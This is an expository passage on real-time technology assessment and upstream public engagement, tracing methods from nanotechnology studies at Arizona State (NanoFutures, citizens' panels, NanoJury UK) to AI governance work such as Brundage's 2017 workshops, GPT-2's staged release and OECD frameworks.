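According to its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008*, Guston's Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) had four programmes of real-time technology assessment, but they did not match the four components exactly. One programme mapped research and another studied public opinion. The other two divided technology assessment and choice between them, one organising deliberation and the other measuring the centre's influence on scientists. Historical analogy no longer had its own programme but continued in individual projects, such as a history of cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a sense of hearing.

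The mapping programme, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected about 1.1 million publication records and 61,000 patents from 1990 to mid-2006. Its researchers found that the number of publications from China and other Asian countries was rising rapidly, while the United States and Europe still led in quality. They also had to decide which search terms counted as nanotechnology, which was difficult because the field is so loosely defined. A European observatory later adopted their search terms.

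In 2007 the opinion programme surveyed 1,015 members of the American public and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers. It found the researchers through the mapping programme's database, the kind of link called for in the 2002 paper. About a quarter of the public had never heard of nanotechnology, the same proportion as in 2004. The researchers expected more benefits than the public did, but they were also more worried about pollution and new health problems. CNS-ASU thought this might be unique among emerging technologies, since experts usually see less risk than lay people.

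The deliberation programme wrote ten short descriptions of imaginary products, asked scientists whether they were plausible, and kept six. It also organised citizens' panels, with 74 participants at six sites across the country.

The programme that studied the centre's own influence had the hardest question to answer and, at first, the smallest budget. It received about $76,000 in 2007–08, compared with $341,000 for mapping, and about $204,000 the next year. Its staff interviewed the centre's scientific collaborators in 2006 for a baseline and again in 2007. They concluded that working with social scientists had "at least modest effect" on the scientists' knowledge, identity and practice. The annual reports describe no comparison group, so this evidence has the same gap as the test from S to S′.

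The clearest individual case came from a November 2007 workshop about a "doc-in-a-box", a device that would detect diseases before symptoms appeared. One doctoral student was so struck by the problem of detecting incurable diseases that she switched her research from diagnosing Alzheimer's disease to diagnosing infections. This is very close to what Guston and Sarewitz had hoped to see: a discussion of a possible future, a changed research decision, and a stated reason connecting the two. However, the case involves only one student, and the record is imprecise, since CNS-ASU named the original disease as Alzheimer's in one passage and called it only "exotic" in another.

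### The "end-to-end" study of the brain

In May 2007 the centre began to apply all its programmes to one subject, nanotechnology and the human brain. It called this an "end-to-end" assessment. The subject suited the method because the research was fairly new and might lead to implants that treated disease or enhanced healthy people.

The mapping began with a search that found 1,739 papers published between 1990 and 2006. The team then added many more search terms for brain diseases, structures and functions, and included papers from 2007 and 2008, which raised the total to about 10,000. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* puts output at about 1,600 papers in each of those two years, so most of the increase came from the added terms. Roughly 40 per cent of the work was American. The map showed that nanotechnology had already reached brain research,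 though many people had assumed that this was still years away.

The map also showed that few papers in the early set dealt with brain implants, which had attracted many of the boldest claims. Much of the set dealt with imaging tiny structures in the brain. This was useful to know before asking the public to discuss implants, because a discussion based on those claims may miss most of the research.

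There was much less media coverage than research. A search of news databases returned 840 items, but after a student removed press releases and irrelevant results, only about 100 news articles remained, spanning some sixteen years.

In 2008 the centre surveyed 556 Americans by telephone about using nanotechnology to enhance people. Support varied enormously with the purpose:

| Proposed use | Support |
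|---|---|
| A video link to the brain that provides artificial eyesight | 88% |
| Devices that detect disease early | 84% |
| Implants that improve soldiers' performance in battle | 30% |
| Drugs that prevent prisoners from escaping | 22% |
| Brain implants that provide a basic link to a computer | 20% |

The artificial eye and the computer link both connect a machine to the brain, yet more than four times as many people supported the eye. A general question about "brain implants" would have hidden this difference. Respondents also worried about fairness. According to CNS-ASU, 62 per cent expected that only the wealthiest Americans would get enhancements, and 72 per cent wanted the government to guarantee equal access. But 61 per cent had heard nothing about the subject before the interviewer called, so many were probably reacting to a one-sentence description and might have answered differently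 after an hour's discussion.

The study showed that the components could inform one another. For example, the citizens' panels and the survey shared questions, and the panels discussed one of the imaginary products, a device that linked to the brain. There is less evidence of the last step of the 2002 scheme. The centre listed results for the study about the research, the press and public opinion, but no case of a brain researcher changing plans because of them.

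It was also slow for an assessment in "real time". The centre expected to publish the full results as a book in late 2009, but the book came out in 2013. The centre shared some findings earlier, presenting the survey data at a briefing for the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus in March 2009.

### Scale and participation

Guston and Sarewitz had foreseen that nanotechnology would be too large a field for a single assessment. In 2002 every country with a substantial research system was already working on it, and its applications were as different as gene therapy and computer memory. They proposed to start with pilot projects that were likely to succeed and let the successes persuade others. They compared this with energy efficiency, which had taken decades to become a normal concern of business. Choosing the easiest cases is a reasonable way to win support, but it reveals little about whether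 a method works in general. Even after the Arizona State centre narrowed its subject to the brain, it faced 10,000 papers.

They also worried that few people would want to take part. It is hard to identify who has a stake in a technology when its effects are still unknown, and public concern usually develops after products are on sale. They suggested choosing subjects that resembled existing controversies, so that interested groups would already exist. Otherwise, organisers might have to advertise for participants and pay them, as medical researchers do for trials. The centre did both, offering $500 to each person who completed the citizens' panels.

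Paying people helps more with attendance than with representation. Someone who comes for $500 may deliberate carefully, but no affected group has sent them or is waiting to act on what they decide. If organisers prefer subjects that resemble old controversies, they will tend to overlook technologies whose problems are new.

Scientists' participation also mattered. The centre's activities involved three graduate students in science and engineering in its first year and 58 in its fourth. But over the first three years, only a little more than a third stayed involved from one year to the next, according to CNS-ASU. Most of those who stayed had started with an organised activity, such as a trip to Washington to see how science policy works, and few with a study of their own laboratory.

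### The components that exist for AI

Versions of all four components exist for AI, mostly in separate institutions. Writers on AI policy often use historical analogies, especially with nuclear weapons. Stanford University's AI Index tracks publications, investment and technical progress, and the research group Epoch AI keeps databases of models and the computing power used to train them. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of public and expert opinion much like the one from 2007. It found that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The Government Accountability Office, which does research and audits for Congress, has assessed the effects of generative AI. None of this work has a known link to real-time technology assessment.

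The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has connected anticipatory governance to AI more deliberately. In 2024 it published a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. "Strategic intelligence" includes monitoring, technology assessment and foresight. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applied the framework to AI.

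This transfer is documented, and it happened through both an institution and people. The OECD presented the AI report to its working party on bio-, nano- and converging technologies, whose delegates contributed to it. Perset and colleagues thank David Winickoff for helping to guide and co-ordinate the wider project. Before he joined the OECD, Winickoff was a professor at Berkeley, and CNS-ASU listed him among the staff of its deliberation programme. They also thank Douglas Robinson, who wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Twente on constructive technology assessment of nanotechnologies. Through these two men, the report has links to both the American and the Dutch methods.

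Much of the method is missing from Perset and colleagues' account of AI governance. They mainly sort the OECD's existing work on AI under the framework's five headings. The OECD's AI Principles, their main example of guiding values, date from 2019, five years before the framework. They call the five elements interdependent but do not set out a procedure in which, say, a finding from monitoring becomes a question for the public and then leads to a change in research. Their examples of engagement range from blogs and social media to public consultations and groups of officials and experts, but none has lay people and AI researchers rewriting a scenario together. The difference partly reflects the audience, since the OECD advises governments, whereas Guston and Sarewitz wanted to influence scientists at work.

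The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is the most concrete of these tools. It uses software to collect news reports of harm, or possible harm, involving AI systems. Perset and colleagues present it as a way to spot "weak signals" of future threats. It resembles the media analysis in communication and early warning, but it works at a later stage. The 2002 scheme would have looked for concerns about zeolites before anyone made the materials, while an AI incident usually reaches the news after someone has released a system and something has gone wrong. The monitor can still give a narrower kind of early warning if a few small incidents reveal a problem before it becomes common.

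Its dependence on the press is a weakness. Journalists are more likely to report a striking deepfake than a biased system that rejects loan applications, so a rise in reports may reflect growing press interest more than growing harm. Such data can also need a lot of cleaning. In the Arizona State search, only about 100 of 840 items were usable news articles.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) proposes a more specialised body, a global observatory that would practise anticipatory governance in the nuclear industry. People in nuclear energy are adopting AI quickly, while its consequences for safety, security and the control of nuclear materials remain poorly understood. Limiting the observatory to one industry would ease the problem of scale. Participation might be easier too, because nuclear power already has identifiable stakeholders in its regulators, operators and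 organised critics. The proposal offers no evidence yet that an observatory would change what engineers build.

### Why nobody has joined them up

No AI programme appears to have linked all four components and then tracked how they affected researchers' decisions. The available tools serve different users. A government official may consult the Incidents Monitor and a journalist may quote the Pew survey, but neither is responsible for taking the results to an AI laboratory and recording how researchers respond.

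Mapping AI research would be particularly difficult. The Georgia Tech researchers could learn a lot about nanotechnology from papers and patents because universities did much of the work and published it. The leading AI companies keep many of their most important methods private, so an outsider's map would cover academic research fairly well but the most advanced systems badly. The companies' own social researchers could see more, but they would be assessing their employers.

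Speed is another obstacle. The end-to-end study took about two years to produce its main results, while leading AI companies release new models several times a year. A scenario about one model could be out of date before a citizens' panel meets. Assessors would do better to choose a question that outlasts individual models, such as whether companies should design chatbots to act as companions for children.

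Recruiting participants should be much easier for AI. The Arizona State researchers had to explain nanotechnology to people who had never heard of it, whereas many people already use AI at work or have children who use it for homework. They can speak from experience about what they want changed. But because AI is already in use, the discussion starts later, when companies have customers, revenue and expensive data centres to protect.

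## Scenarios in place of predictions

Real-time technology assessment starts from a scenario of a technology's effects, which someone has to write before the technology exists. Writing and using such scenarios is called foresight.

Pierre Wack developed scenario planning, the best-known foresight method, at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1960s and 1970s. Advocates say it saved Shell from paralysis during the 1970s oil crisis because managers had already thought through such a shock. One company's success is weak evidence for a method, but many other organisations tried scenario planning because of this story.

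Suppose a health service has to decide what to do about a device that detects diseases before symptoms appear. Planners write several accounts of how the device might turn out. In one, it is cheap and accurate. In another, it works but mostly finds diseases that doctors cannot treat, and in a third it raises so many false alarms that healthy people fill the hospitals. Engineers check whether the device could work as described. Doctors, patients and insurers then discuss what each account would mean for them.

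The planners next test each possible decision against every scenario. Giving the device to every household works well if it is accurate and finds treatable diseases, but badly otherwise. A ban prevents false alarms but gives up all the benefits. A trial in a few clinics, with counselling for patients who get bad news, is tolerable in every scenario. Planners call such a decision robust, and they can agree on it without agreeing about which future is most likely. However, a trial would delay wider use of the device if it turned out to be excellent.

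### Plausibility and probability

A future is plausible if someone can explain how it could come about without contradicting what people already know. Its probability is how likely it is compared with everything else that might happen. A fire in a particular house next year is plausible, because anyone can describe how it might start. Although the fire is improbable, the owner still has good reason to buy a smoke alarm.

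Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent over a complete list of outcomes, and the planners did not believe anyone could write such a list for the distant future.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more plausible, but also makes it less probable, because every detail has to come true. If a scenario depends on five steps in a row, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the sequence has only about a 33 per cent chance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that professionals, too, can mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one. They asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group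 gave higher estimates, although the combination could not be more likely than the break alone.

Scholars of foresight disagree about how sharply to separate plausibility from probability. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) treat plausibility as a central quality standard for scenarios and ask how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) questions distinctions that the field had accepted for decades. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann adds the difficulty that anyone judging a scenario has to decide what would be plausible in an imagined world.

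### The NanoFutures scenes

The Arizona State centre's main foresight exercise was NanoFutures, which produced the imaginary products that its citizens' panels and website users discussed. Selin (2011), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, explains how she and her colleagues wrote and tested them. They took ideas from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and chose a mixture of near and distant technologies related to human biology and enhancement. These are the six descriptions they kept:

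- **Engineered tissues:** a system prints living tissue with its own blood vessels, so that doctors can build new organs.
- **Living with a brain chip:** an implant feeds information into the brain while the user rests.
- **Automated sewer surveillance:** very fast DNA sequencing of waste water screens large populations.
- **Disease detector:** a device tracks a person's protein levels for signs of illness before symptoms appear.
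- **Barless prison:** prisoners receive an injected drug that a radio signal activates if they cross a boundary.
- **Bionic eyes:** an implant looks like a normal eye but adds magnification, infrared and night vision.

The team called these descriptions "scenes" because, unlike ordinary scenarios, they had no plot. Each one read like technical sales literature and left out the product's effects on politics, money or family life. The team wanted readers to supply those effects themselves, and by including a scandal or a protest it would have been telling them what to worry about.

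This approach had drawbacks, some of which Selin acknowledges. Describing a future as a set of products encourages people to think like consumers, which may keep them from asking deeper questions about identity or religion. A sales description also presents the product as already built, so readers can easily discuss who should get a brain chip without asking whether anyone should pay for the research.

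The team then checked whether the products were technically plausible, because scientists tended to dismiss talk of nanotechnology's future as impossible before anyone could discuss its effects. In workshops, Arizona State scientists and engineers judged whether each product could work and suggested improvements. They also listed the search terms they would use to start a research project on the product. Colleagues at Georgia Tech searched 4,700 publications for these terms to see who was already working on the necessary science. Finally, the workshop participants worked backwards from the product to a "roadmap" of obstacles, with estimated dates for overcoming them.

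Most scenes needed only small changes. A senior scientist approved the sewer scene, saying "yes, that is exactly how it would work". (Health agencies in many countries began monitoring sewage for the coronavirus in 2020.) The brain chip became a network of chips because scientists did not know enough about where the brain handles memory.

The checks did remove a scene about adjustable tattoos, in which people would use small electromagnets to move magnetic ink under the skin and change the design. An engineer showed with equations that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. He then became absorbed in rescuing the idea and put considerable effort into a product that would work, a tattoo that a magnet could remove completely.

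The standard was otherwise quite lenient. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the necessary work, the facilitator asked whether the device would function if researchers overcame one technical hurdle. A yes meant only that the scientist knew of nothing else that would rule the device out. The literature search could show that people were working on a problem, but not that they would solve it.

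The choice of experts may also have made approval easier. A mass mailing to Arizona State scientists had little success, even after the team delivered some scenes by hand. Most of those who eventually came already knew the centre or had experience of science policy. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, a commentary on the project, Von Schomberg (2011) argues that good policy also requires identifying the social problems scientists implicitly assume they are solving. Technical checks would miss these. The barless prison, for instance, is designed to solve the problem of escape, whereas a prison reformer might start with overcrowding or reoffending.

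In May 2008 the centre put the scenes on a website where people could argue about them, rewrite them or add their own. It invited social scientists, campaign groups, nanotechnology researchers, policy specialists, Arizona State graduates and former members of its citizens' panels. It also invited enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing, and the Foresight Institute's *Nanodot readers invited to create/edit nano-scenarios* reproduced the invitation to "read, revise, rant". None of the centre's six scenes described an assembler, though believers in Drexler's machines could add one that did.

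In *Envisioning nanotechnology*, Selin and Hudson later examined how far the site had produced genuine dialogue. Selin had reported interest from science teachers, museum staff, defence analysts and an environmental group, which suggests the scenes were useful for teaching and discussion. She recorded several changes to the scenes but none to a scientist's research plans.

### From Arizona State to AI

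Miles Brundage's work is the clearest documented transfer of foresight from nanotechnology to AI. Guston chaired his doctoral committee at Arizona State, which included Erik Fisher, known for placing social scientists in laboratories, and Lauren Keeler, a co-author of the 2013 article on plausibility. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, Brundage (2016) argued that people studying AI's effects should learn from responsible innovation, a framework that had absorbed much of anticipatory governance. Scholars had mostly applied it to fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Brundage then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied large-scale risks, and later at OpenAI.

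In his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) judged AI governance against the four parts of responsible innovation and found it weak on all of them. On anticipation, researchers discussed many possible futures but used different methods and seldom built on one another's work. On inclusion, few affected people had a say. On reflexivity, AI experts wrongly assumed that their colleagues shared their expectations about the speed of progress. On responsiveness, the field had produced plenty of ethical principles, but there was little sign that researchers worked differently as a result.

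Brundage compared AI with energy, where governments collect data regularly and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change brings together expert judgements and makes their uncertainties explicit. AI had no equivalent, and he gave examples of developments its researchers had failed to foresee. In 2005, contributors to a collection on AI's next 25 years mentioned neural networks only in passing, as one machine learning tool among many. Within about a decade, neural networks dominated the field. Governments have since begun to fill this gap. In January 2025, an international group of experts backed by 30 countries published the first International AI Safety Report, which partly follows the climate panel's model.

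Brundage tried three methods himself: scenario planning, expert elicitation and formal modelling. The modelling was the least successful. He and an engineer, David Kristoffersson, tried to simulate what happens when AI developers share their research. If one developer has a capability of 10 and another has 20, sharing everything would not bring both to 30, because their knowledge overlaps and neither can copy the other's staff or hardware. Brundage tried several rules, including one that raised every developer to the leader's level. The model ended up with so many settings that its results were often implausible, and he never finished it. He had planned to use its results in his scenario workshop.

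### The Oxford workshop

Brundage and Keeler ran the workshop in June 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute. The 11 participants were mostly white men who already took part in discussions of AI's future. They began with a long list of uncertainties and looked for two that were important, impossible to settle in advance and open to human influence.

The scenarios started from two uncertainties about AI. One was whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate in developing it, and the other was how far governments would "securitise" it, meaning treat it mainly as a security matter. Combining the two gave four possible worlds, which small groups then described.

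| | More cooperation | More competition |
|---|---|---|
| **More securitised** | "Collective Security": fear of attacks by small groups and hope of medical gains bring governments and large companies together | Unnamed: rival states use export controls, nationalisation and strong surveillance, with cyber-conflict and drone warfare |
| **Less securitised** | "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete on products but share research, as in large international science projects | "The Market for AI": investors remain powerful, and companies automate whatever they can collect data about |

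The matrix separated whether governments treat AI as a security matter from whether they compete over it, two ideas that participants had been conflating. The group could imagine governments cooperating out of fear, as they do in arms control, although people often assume that security concerns lead to competition. According to Brundage, the discussion produced research topics, such as where companies make computing hardware and whether trusted third parties could mediate between states. Participants also thought of possible misuses, including AI assistants designed to be extremely addictive.

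The exercise is better judged by whether it helped the participants to think or act differently at the time than by how well its scenarios match later events. Some details do look perceptive now, since the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and the addictiveness of chatbots has become a common worry. But four worlds that cover every combination of two broad trends will almost always include something that later happens.

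Brundage had predicted that participants would become less confident about the future. He asked them to rate their confidence before and after, from 0 for a guess to 100 for certainty. The average barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. In written comments, one participant reported a better appreciation of China's role, and another had started to consider a wider variety of scenarios. A third had learned things but was unsure whether this had affected their preferences.

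The group spent so long choosing the two uncertainties that it had no time to turn its notes into full stories, compare the worlds or look for robust decisions. Afterwards Brundage searched two influential policy documents, a 2016 White House report and a 2017 paper by the law professor Ryan Calo, for words connected with the workshop's themes. Neither contained the word "terrorist", and he took such omissions as a sign that the workshop had found gaps in current thinking. It had found some, but a missing word does not show that a policy would fail. To test that, someone would have to work out the consequences of a particular recommendation, such as publishing more research openly, in each of the four worlds.

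### What the experts agreed on

Expert elicitation is a systematic way of collecting specialists' judgements on questions with too little data. Brundage used it twice in 2017, as a survey at the June workshop and at a larger meeting in February.

Nine people answered the June survey both before and after the scenario exercise. Their median estimate for when AI would reach broadly human-level ability was around the middle of the century, similar to the result of a much larger survey of AI researchers. They also agreed on some facts about the present. Eight said the AI community was mostly open with its research, and the ninth said it was completely open.

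The nine respondents disagreed about what should happen next. Four wanted the community to be mostly closed in future, two wanted it completely open, one wanted it mostly open, and two wanted an even mixture. They also disagreed about whether AI capabilities should be spread widely or concentrated in a few hands. Nine people cannot represent a profession, but their answers suggest that better forecasts might not settle arguments about AI policy, because people who agree about the facts may still want different futures.

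The February meeting, "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence", dealt with deliberate misuse. Brundage ran it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. About three dozen specialists attended, from fields including machine learning, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and autonomous weapons. On the first day they gave talks on threats and worked in groups to decide which deserved most attention. On the second day they discussed countermeasures and filled in a survey on which would be useful and feasible. They were nearly unanimous about some and deeply divided over others.

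The organisers and their co-authors then circulated drafts of a report on the malicious use of AI to dozens more experts and published it in February 2018. Proposals about openness were especially controversial. AI researchers were willing to discuss how criminals might use their work but were more sceptical about changing how they published it.

The report anticipated the broad danger of AI-made media but missed one of the first serious abuses. Shortly before publication, internet users began putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which became known as "deepfakes". The workshop participants had not considered that people would use the same technique against former partners. Specialists in online abuse or domestic violence might well have thought of this.

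### GPT-2 and the decision to wait

The report also drew attention to the risks of computer-generated text, and a year later OpenAI had to decide how to handle them. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of writing for several paragraphs. Brundage, by then at OpenAI, co-wrote the announcement, which warned that people could use the model to produce disinformation on a large scale.

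OpenAI first released only the smallest of the model's four versions, which had about 124 million parameters (numbers set during training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible misuse with help from experts on disinformation, bias and online abuse. They found that the model's text could deceive people and that malicious users could, with some engineering, steer the model towards propaganda. It would also be hard to tell the model's writing from a person's by statistical means.

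Brundage explains that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to learn from the smaller versions and to avoid an irreversible decision about the largest. OpenAI could release a bigger model later, but it could not take back one it had already released. In scenario planning terms, the decision was fairly robust, because it would delay OpenAI by some months if GPT-2 was harmless and give others time to prepare if it was dangerous.

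A person trained at Arizona State links a workshop on misuse, a published warning and OpenAI's changed release plan for GPT-2. This link is the strongest evidence in AI that this kind of foresight affected a decision, but it does not prove that the workshop caused the plan. OpenAI had already said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. It might have held GPT-2 back without the workshop, perhaps with less research into how people could misuse it.

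It is also uncertain whether waiting did much good. In August 2019 two young computer scientists released their own version of the largest model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. When OpenAI did so, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could reasonably say that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but the company could not have known in February how much misuse there would be, so the delay may still have been sensible.

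### Who writes the scenarios

Staff at a research centre wrote the NanoFutures scenes, and specialists wrote the Oxford ones. Others have asked people closer to the technology or its effects to write scenarios. *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation* describes guidelines that helped student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, imagine the future of their own inventions.

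Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger have extended this approach to AI's users, citing work on anticipatory governance. In a study published in 2024, they asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators, such as journalists, to write short scenarios about harm from generative AI in the news. The researchers sorted the harms into themes, looked at the remedies people proposed, and compared the three groups. The groups differed in the harms they expected.

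The same researchers asked 106 Americans to write stories about the future effects of personal chatbots, good or bad, and to explain why these effects mattered to them. The effects people imagined varied with their background and attitude to AI. These studies, along with the workshop participants' failure to foresee how people would abuse deepfakes, suggest that who writes the scenarios affects which harms are identified, but they do not show that lay people are better at identifying harms. Checks like those in NanoFutures could help to tell whether a harm that only one group mentions is an important discovery or a misunderstanding of the technology.

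Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos then used scenarios to judge a law. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write pairs of stories about harms from generative AI in the media. In each pair, one story took place under the European Union's rule that people must be told when content is AI-generated, and the other took place without it. A group of 234 people rated the stories on several scales, including how severe and how plausible the harm was. Their ratings suggested that the rule would help with harms to work and well-being, but would do little about harms to social cohesion or security.

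The method is cheap, and policymakers could use it to compare several drafts of a rule before adopting one. But the ratings depend on how GPT-4 portrays the rule's effects. If the model wrote a more hopeful ending whenever a law appeared in the story, readers would rate the law as effective regardless of how it worked in practice. Researchers could check for this by having lawyers or journalists write some of the stories, or by inserting a law that everyone agrees is useless.

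Experts have also used the policy Delphi to consider the future of AI governance in Europe. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. A policy Delphi uses the rounds to bring out disagreements about what governments should do, without pushing the group towards consensus. In one published in 2025, experts judged how desirable various developments were and, separately, how probable. They largely agreed that whether European AI rules stay useful will depend more on enforcement than on technical details. They also thought that citizens should take a greater part in governing AI, but did not expect this to happen.

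## Consulting the public early

In the 2000s, British and American researchers tried to involve citizens in decisions about nanotechnology before most of its products existed. They called this upstream public engagement. The term compares innovation to a river, with research upstream and products in shops and homes downstream. By the time products get there, companies and governments have usually invested too much to change their plans easily.

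### The argument for moving upstream

In 2003 the British government held a national debate, GM Nation?, on genetically modified crops that companies had already spent years developing. Wilsdon, at the think tank Demos, and Willis, at the environmental group Green Alliance, argued in *See-through Science* (2004) that the debate's biggest flaw was that it came too late to affect the research or the industry's commitments.

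British scientists had already tried two other responses to public mistrust. From the mid-1980s they concentrated on explaining science better, assuming that people objected to it because they did not understand it, an assumption social scientists call the deficit model. After about 2000, scientific institutions turned to dialogue through focus groups and citizens' juries. Wilsdon and Willis complained that the institutions mostly asked about risk, and not about who would own a technology, who would benefit from it or whether anyone needed it.

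The maker of a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles might educate the public with a leaflet on how the particles block ultraviolet light, or test acceptance by asking a focus group whether they would buy the sunscreen and which label worried them least. Both would happen after the sunscreen had been developed. Upstream engagement would take place years earlier, while a funding agency was choosing between research on sunscreens, water filters and cancer drugs, and people could say which they would rather pay for.

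Governments may consult the public because they think democracy requires it, because they want to build trust in a policy they have already chosen, or because they expect the answers to improve the decision. Wilsdon and Willis thought public engagement had to shape decisions, and they doubted that GM Nation? was ever meant to do so. Ministers had not said what they would do with the results.

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report with the Royal Academy of Engineering, was the second British publication that summer to address the idea, and gave it official weight. It followed a year-long inquiry that the government had requested. The working group included an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer advocate alongside scientists and engineers, and it commissioned an opinion survey and two public workshops. The report made 21 recommendations,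 including one for public debate before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear".

According to *Moving engagement "upstream"* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007), the academies thought nanotechnology was still upstream because governments and companies had yet to make many of the important investment decisions, the more radical effects were still hypothetical, and the British media had paid the subject little attention. The paper's own working definition of upstream engagement is discussion among affected people early in research and development, "in advance of significant applications or social controversy".

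Ministers quickly agreed, and told Parliament in March 2005 that they would "facilitate a dialogue" between scientists and the public (Hansard, 2005). But their reasons differed from those of Wilsdon and Willis. The government's ten-year science strategy supported upstream debate partly because public scepticism might otherwise hold back technologies that were ready to use. A government with that aim may see a consultation as a failure if the public dislikes the technology.

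Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon saw a related danger after interviewing 24 people involved in the nanotechnology debate. Officials who had once blamed opposition on a lack of knowledge might now blame it on a lack of consultation, and still not consider that the opponents could be right.

It was also unclear whether the public had lost faith in science. *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, noted that Demos sounded much less confident in a follow-up report. That report quoted a poll in which 86 per cent of British people thought science made a good contribution to society, five percentage points more than before. The better argument for consulting people early is that they will pay for a technology and live with it, whether or not they trust scientists.

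### NanoJury UK

Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, a nanotechnology researcher at Cambridge, started the best-known British exercise, NanoJury UK, in 2005. *The Guardian* was their media partner, and PEALS, a research centre at Newcastle University, ran the sessions. Greenpeace had spent years campaigning against genetically modified crops. In *NanoJury UK*, Parr explains that he wanted campaigners to influence a technology early, before they had to try to stop it, and that he thought studies of risk had drowned out the broader issues in the crops debate.

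The organisers recruited in Calderdale, a district of West Yorkshire, by writing to people on the electoral register and asking youth and community workers to suggest others. Singh's *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* gives the number of recruits as 25. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) counts 16 jurors, so some recruits probably left or never started.

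PEALS insisted that the jurors begin with a subject of their own choice, because many community leaders had grown tired of consultations that officials ignored. The jurors chose young people, exclusion and crime in their area, and spent eight evenings on the subject. They heard from youth workers, drug rehabilitation workers and senior police officers.

The jurors then spent ten evenings on nanotechnology, each lasting two and a half hours. A panel drawn from organisations with different views of the technology picked six witnesses. Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, answered any requests for clarification and left the room. The jurors worked out their questions in small groups, then called the witness back to answer them. This gave less confident jurors time to think and made it harder for an expert to dominate. One witness, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, argued for a moratorium on nanotechnology.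 The whole exercise cost £45,000 in cash up to June 2005 and also relied on a good deal of unpaid work.

The jurors agreed on twenty recommendations, with different levels of support. Four of them travelled to London in September 2005 and presented the ones they thought the jury felt most strongly about:

- The government should fund medicines that use nanotechnology and make them available to everyone on the National Health Service.
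- It should support nanotechnologies that bring jobs to Britain.
- Scientists should communicate better, since some jurors had felt patronised and disliked the long words.
- Manufacturers should label products containing manufactured nanoparticles in plain English.

The jurors also recommended safety tests on nanoparticles, development of solar cells, more openness about where public research money went, and further citizens' juries. In one recommendation, they said nanotechnologies would be good only if they gave people more leisure time with their families. They did not ask for a moratorium. Parr admitted that the list might look like a mixture of "the obvious and the implausible", but thought it raised questions well beyond science policy. A nanoscientist cannot decide whether the health service will offer a new drug to everyone, and Parr could not see who in science policy was responsible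 for such questions.

The official reaction was polite. Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, Jones's account of the launch, reports that the chair of the government's nanotechnology group promised to put the recommendations to its policy meetings and report back. He warned that such exercises would not "by themselves directly determine policy" but would provide "social intelligence". The Department of Trade and Industry promised a response "in the short term", but had neither replied nor explained its silence by the time Singh wrote his account.

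The government's structure was partly to blame. According to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005), working groups at the launch could find no part of government that saw the jury's broad concerns, such as the direction of research spending, as its job. Unlike a recommendation on labelling, which could go to a regulator, a recommendation about the purpose of research had no obvious recipient.

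The independent evaluators were more positive. In *Reflecting upon the UK's Citizens' Jury on Nanotechnologies*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2006) called the jury a successful first step and found its recommendations balanced, which they took as a sign that scientists and businesses need not fear public engagement. At the launch, Pidgeon had praised the representative jury, the oversight panel and the direct link to government. The link proved weaker than it had looked. The other two strengths concern how well the organisers ran the jury, and even a well-run jury may not affect any decision.

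There was also little press coverage. Jones found only one short article in the national newspapers, in *The Guardian*, and suspected there would have been far more if the jurors had opposed nanotechnology.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The American exercise was larger and produced much better data. Congress had mentioned citizens' panels in its 2003 nanotechnology law. In March 2008, the Arizona State centre and North Carolina State University held panels at six sites, from New Hampshire to California. The panels discussed human enhancement, the use of technology to give healthy people new or greater abilities.

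*National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the design. The organisers advertised in newspapers and online, then chose panellists who roughly matched the population. Each panellist received a 61-page background document, which included imaginary products from the centre's NanoFutures project. A nanotechnology specialist in Washington and an official of the Danish Board of Technology, which had developed the consensus conference, checked the document for balance.

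Each panel met in person for a weekend at the start of the month. All six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they questioned five experts, including a brain-implant researcher and a specialist in medical technology regulation. Each panel wrote its own report during a second weekend. Panellists who finished received $500.

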